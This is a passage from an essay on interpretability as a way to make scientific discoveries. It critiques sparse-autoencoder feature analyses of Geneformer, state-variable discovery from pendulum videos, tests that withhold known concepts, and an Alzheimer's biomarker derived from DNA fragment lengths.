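A label of this kind is weaker evidence than a high F1 score that a feature matches a concept. Suppose a process involves 1% of all genes. Finding five of them among a feature's top 20 would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the feature would get the label, even though the other 15 genes might have nothing to do with the process. The share of features that get a label also varies with the model and the set-up. For AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model, *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports labels for about 64% of SAE features and about 34% of the raw activations.

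Studying only labelled features, which are easier to interpret, can overstate how closely a model's processing follows known biology. In his circuit-tracing study of Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed 30 well-labelled features in each of four layers and recorded which later features changed. Among the resulting links between labelled features, 52.9% connected two features that shared a database term. This is limited evidence that the model follows known biology, because the study did not test unlabelled features as sources of links, and a feature with an unusually large number of labels will share one with many others. Some of the linked pairs shared more than 100 terms.

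To remove this bias, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer. He set each feature to zero in 20 cells and counted how many features changed clearly in three later layers. The typical feature affected 284 others, but 72 features affected more than 1,000 each. Of the 20 most connected features, eight had no label.

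Kendiukhov's figures don't support his conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the network. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no label, but labels were missing for 46% of all the features he traced, so 20 features picked at random would include about nine without one. The most connected features were therefore no more likely than the rest to lack a label. A search restricted to labelled features would still have missed those eight, including the third most connected feature in the layer.

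### Discovery, convenience or artefact

An unlabelled feature might be a discovery, such as a group of genes that work together in a way nobody has recorded. It might also be something the network uses for its own processing that corresponds to nothing in the cell. The neutrino model's support feature played this kind of computational role. Or the feature might be an artefact of the measurements or of the SAE.

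Some features in Geneformer may help the model compute rather than represent a biological concept. Kendiukhov compared the directions of first-layer features with those in later layers. Most had a counterpart in no more than three layers, and 60% of these had a label. A small group, 1.8% of the total, persisted through four to ten layers, and only 3.7% of that group had a label. A direction that passes almost unchanged through half the network without matching known biology could well play this computational role, but this is a guess until someone finds out what it does.

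Some features reflect artefacts of measurement. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found technical signals as well as biological ones in the features of three single-cell foundation models. A feature that separates cells processed in different laboratories, for example, would reflect a real difference in the data and be useful for prediction, but we would learn nothing about cells from it.

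The result can also depend on the SAE. When Kendiukhov repeated his circuit tracing with SAEs trained on cells from several tissues, instead of a single leukaemia cell line, the proportion of links with a shared database term rose from 52.9% to 68.8%. Running different cells through the same SAEs barely changed the proportion (68.5%), so how orderly the model's biology looked depended much more on the SAE than on the cells.

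These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at which features are active together. Kendiukhov grouped Geneformer's features into modules that tend to be active together and found that between 95% and 98.5% of the unlabelled features shared a module with labelled ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 modules, which covered nearly every feature, so an unlabelled feature would be very likely to share one with labelled features anyway. He acknowledges this, and says the result shows that most of these features aren't random noise but doesn't show that they have biological meaning.

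We can learn more by intervening on features. Kendiukhov strengthened 14 features, seven of them unlabelled, that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and measured whether the model's output for immature cells moved towards the pattern of mature ones. In the last layer he tested, two unlabelled features and one labelled feature moved the output towards maturity in every cell. This gives the two unlabelled features a provisional description. But the shifts were tiny, about 0.001 to 0.002 on a similarity scale, and since all three features tested in that layer had the same effect, it may be a property of the layer. Strengthening random features there would show whether these two are unusual.

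### When "not in the database" fails the experiment

The circuit-tracing study also shows that a result's absence from the databases means little. Kendiukhov built a map of known biology by connecting processes that share at least three genes, then checked the links he had traced in Geneformer and scGPT against it. Of 37,088 links with labels at both ends, 29,864 (80.5%) were missing from the map, and he describes these as candidate new relationships.

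Kendiukhov tested such candidates against laboratory data by turning the traced links into predictions about pairs of genes. The data came from an experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the others responded. The predictions covered 599 of those genes. They got the direction of the response right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted and measured sizes of the responses were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.038). For 36 of the 599 genes, the predicted targets responded unusually often at the 5% significance level, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

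Links that appeared in both models did hardly better, at 57.3%. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't show that a link is causal. Geneformer and scGPT have different designs and shared about ten times as many links as chance would predict, but both can reproduce the same co-expression pattern without representing its cause.

The test shows that a missing database entry is much more likely to reflect an incomplete database, or the way someone built the map, than a discovery. Some of the unlisted relationships could still be true, because two processes can be related without one gene directly affecting another, and the experiment covered only one cell line.

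### State variables for a filmed pendulum

With a simple physical system, we can at least know how many variables there are to find. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a program with no built-in knowledge of physics to find state variables from videos of moving systems, from double pendulums to flames. State variables are the smallest set of numbers that fully describes a system at a given moment. A simple pendulum has two, its angle and the speed at which the angle changes.

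A later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), sets out the steps in its version of the method. One network compresses the video frames into a list of numbers, with 64 numbers in one version and 8,192 in another. The researchers then estimate how many of these numbers can vary independently. The estimate relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If the system has $d$ state variables, the number of recorded states within a small distance $r$ of a given state grows roughly as

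$$N(r) \propto r^d,$$

so doubling the distance multiplies the neighbours by 4 when $d = 2$ and by 16 when $d = 4$. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers into exactly $d$.

Known physics can be used to check $d$. A rigid double pendulum has two angles and two rates of change, so $d$ should be 4. If one of its arms can stretch, $d$ should be 6. A program that finds the correct $d$ has learned something true about the system, even if nobody can name any of the variables it uses.

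The variables a network learns may never match those in a textbook, because different sets of variables can fully describe the same system. If two angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ fully describe a position, so do $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, and so do infinitely many pairs of nonlinear functions of them. SciNet, for example, learned mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars. A poor match with individual textbook variables can therefore be misleading. A better test is to predict the textbook variables from the whole learned set, and the learned set from the textbook variables. If both predictions succeed, the network has represented known physics using different variables.

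There is no agreed short list of variables for a flickering fire, so the two-way test can't be used. The remaining checks are whether the learned variables predict the flame's later behaviour and whether the estimated $d$ stays the same across different videos and networks.

### Hiding known concepts from the search

Researchers can also test a discovery method on a concept that experts have already labelled. They withhold the labels from the method and check whether it would still have led them to the concept.

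Matching SAE features to labels afterwards, as Simon and Zou did, is an easier test, because researchers use the labels to find the best feature for each concept. Someone making a real discovery has no labels to search with and must decide which features deserve attention. In a stricter test, researchers would therefore use the method to settle on a short list of features before looking at the labels.

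Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, 20 of them match the hidden concept, and an expert has time to study 50. Choosing those 50 at random would include at least one of the 20 with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{50} \approx 0.10.$$

A method that puts one in the expert's 50 for most hidden concepts is clearly useful. If a method ranks all 20 below the thousandth place, it has failed as a means of discovery, even if its best F1 score is excellent.

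Researchers have run tests that withhold known concepts on microscope images of cells (in 2024) and on fish anatomy (in 2025). Anatomy suits these tests because experts agree on where a fin begins and ends. It is also a fairly easy case because a fin is visible in a single picture, so success with fins is little evidence that a method can find concepts that show up only in comparisons between many animals.

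The same idea could test the chess study's novelty filter. If the filter used only human games from before 1900, it should pass ideas that masters worked out in the twentieth century and reject ideas already known by then. Chess historians could check the results, which no one can do for ideas that are still unknown.

### Proposing a concept and then testing it

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found SAEs worse than simpler tools for working with known concepts. On 113 tasks, such as recognising the name of a basketball player, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used a language model's activations directly. In another comparison, with 500 concepts, four simple methods detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting was better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen subject.

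Peng and colleagues argue that these results are weak evidence about discovery, because the researcher supplies the concept in all of these tasks. In the successes they cite, the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. One example is identifying which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. An SAE offers thousands of candidate properties, and the researcher can check which predict clicks.

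The argument is convincing, and it fits what we know about the weaknesses of SAEs. A feature that detects only a tenth of the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but someone may still be able to learn the concept from its examples. They can then label new data and fit a linear probe, which will usually find more of the cases, so the SAE's low recall matters little. It matters more if the SAE misses a concept altogether, since nothing would reveal that it was missing.

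But Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher might discover that it predicts clicks. This is a different goal from finding a chess idea that no grandmaster has had, and success is easier to check because researchers can use the clicks to determine whether the answer is right.

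### Confirmation on independent data

The 2026 work on Alzheimer's disease by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, is a discovery in this modest sense. They examined a model that Prima Mente had trained on fragments of DNA from blood, and reported that its Alzheimer's predictions depended heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Biologists had long been able to measure fragment length, but the claim that it helps detect Alzheimer's was new. The companies reported that this finding held up in a separate group of patients.

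A separate group of patients is a much better check than a second sample from the same data. If the fragment lengths had reflected how one clinic stored its blood samples, the pattern should have failed with samples from elsewhere. Researchers can also write down a rule based on fragment length and test it on patients without the network, so the answer to the medical question hardly depends on whether they interpreted the network correctly.

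A successful biomarker is only indirect evidence for the interpretability method, because a biologist could have tried fragment length on a hunch. To show that the method made the difference, researchers would have to find that its suggestions are confirmed more often than those from a simpler search, such as ranking every measurable property of the fragments by how well it predicts the disease. They would also need a record of the failed suggestions, because one confirmed biomarker is much weaker evidence if it was the best of a thousand candidates than if it was one of the first five.
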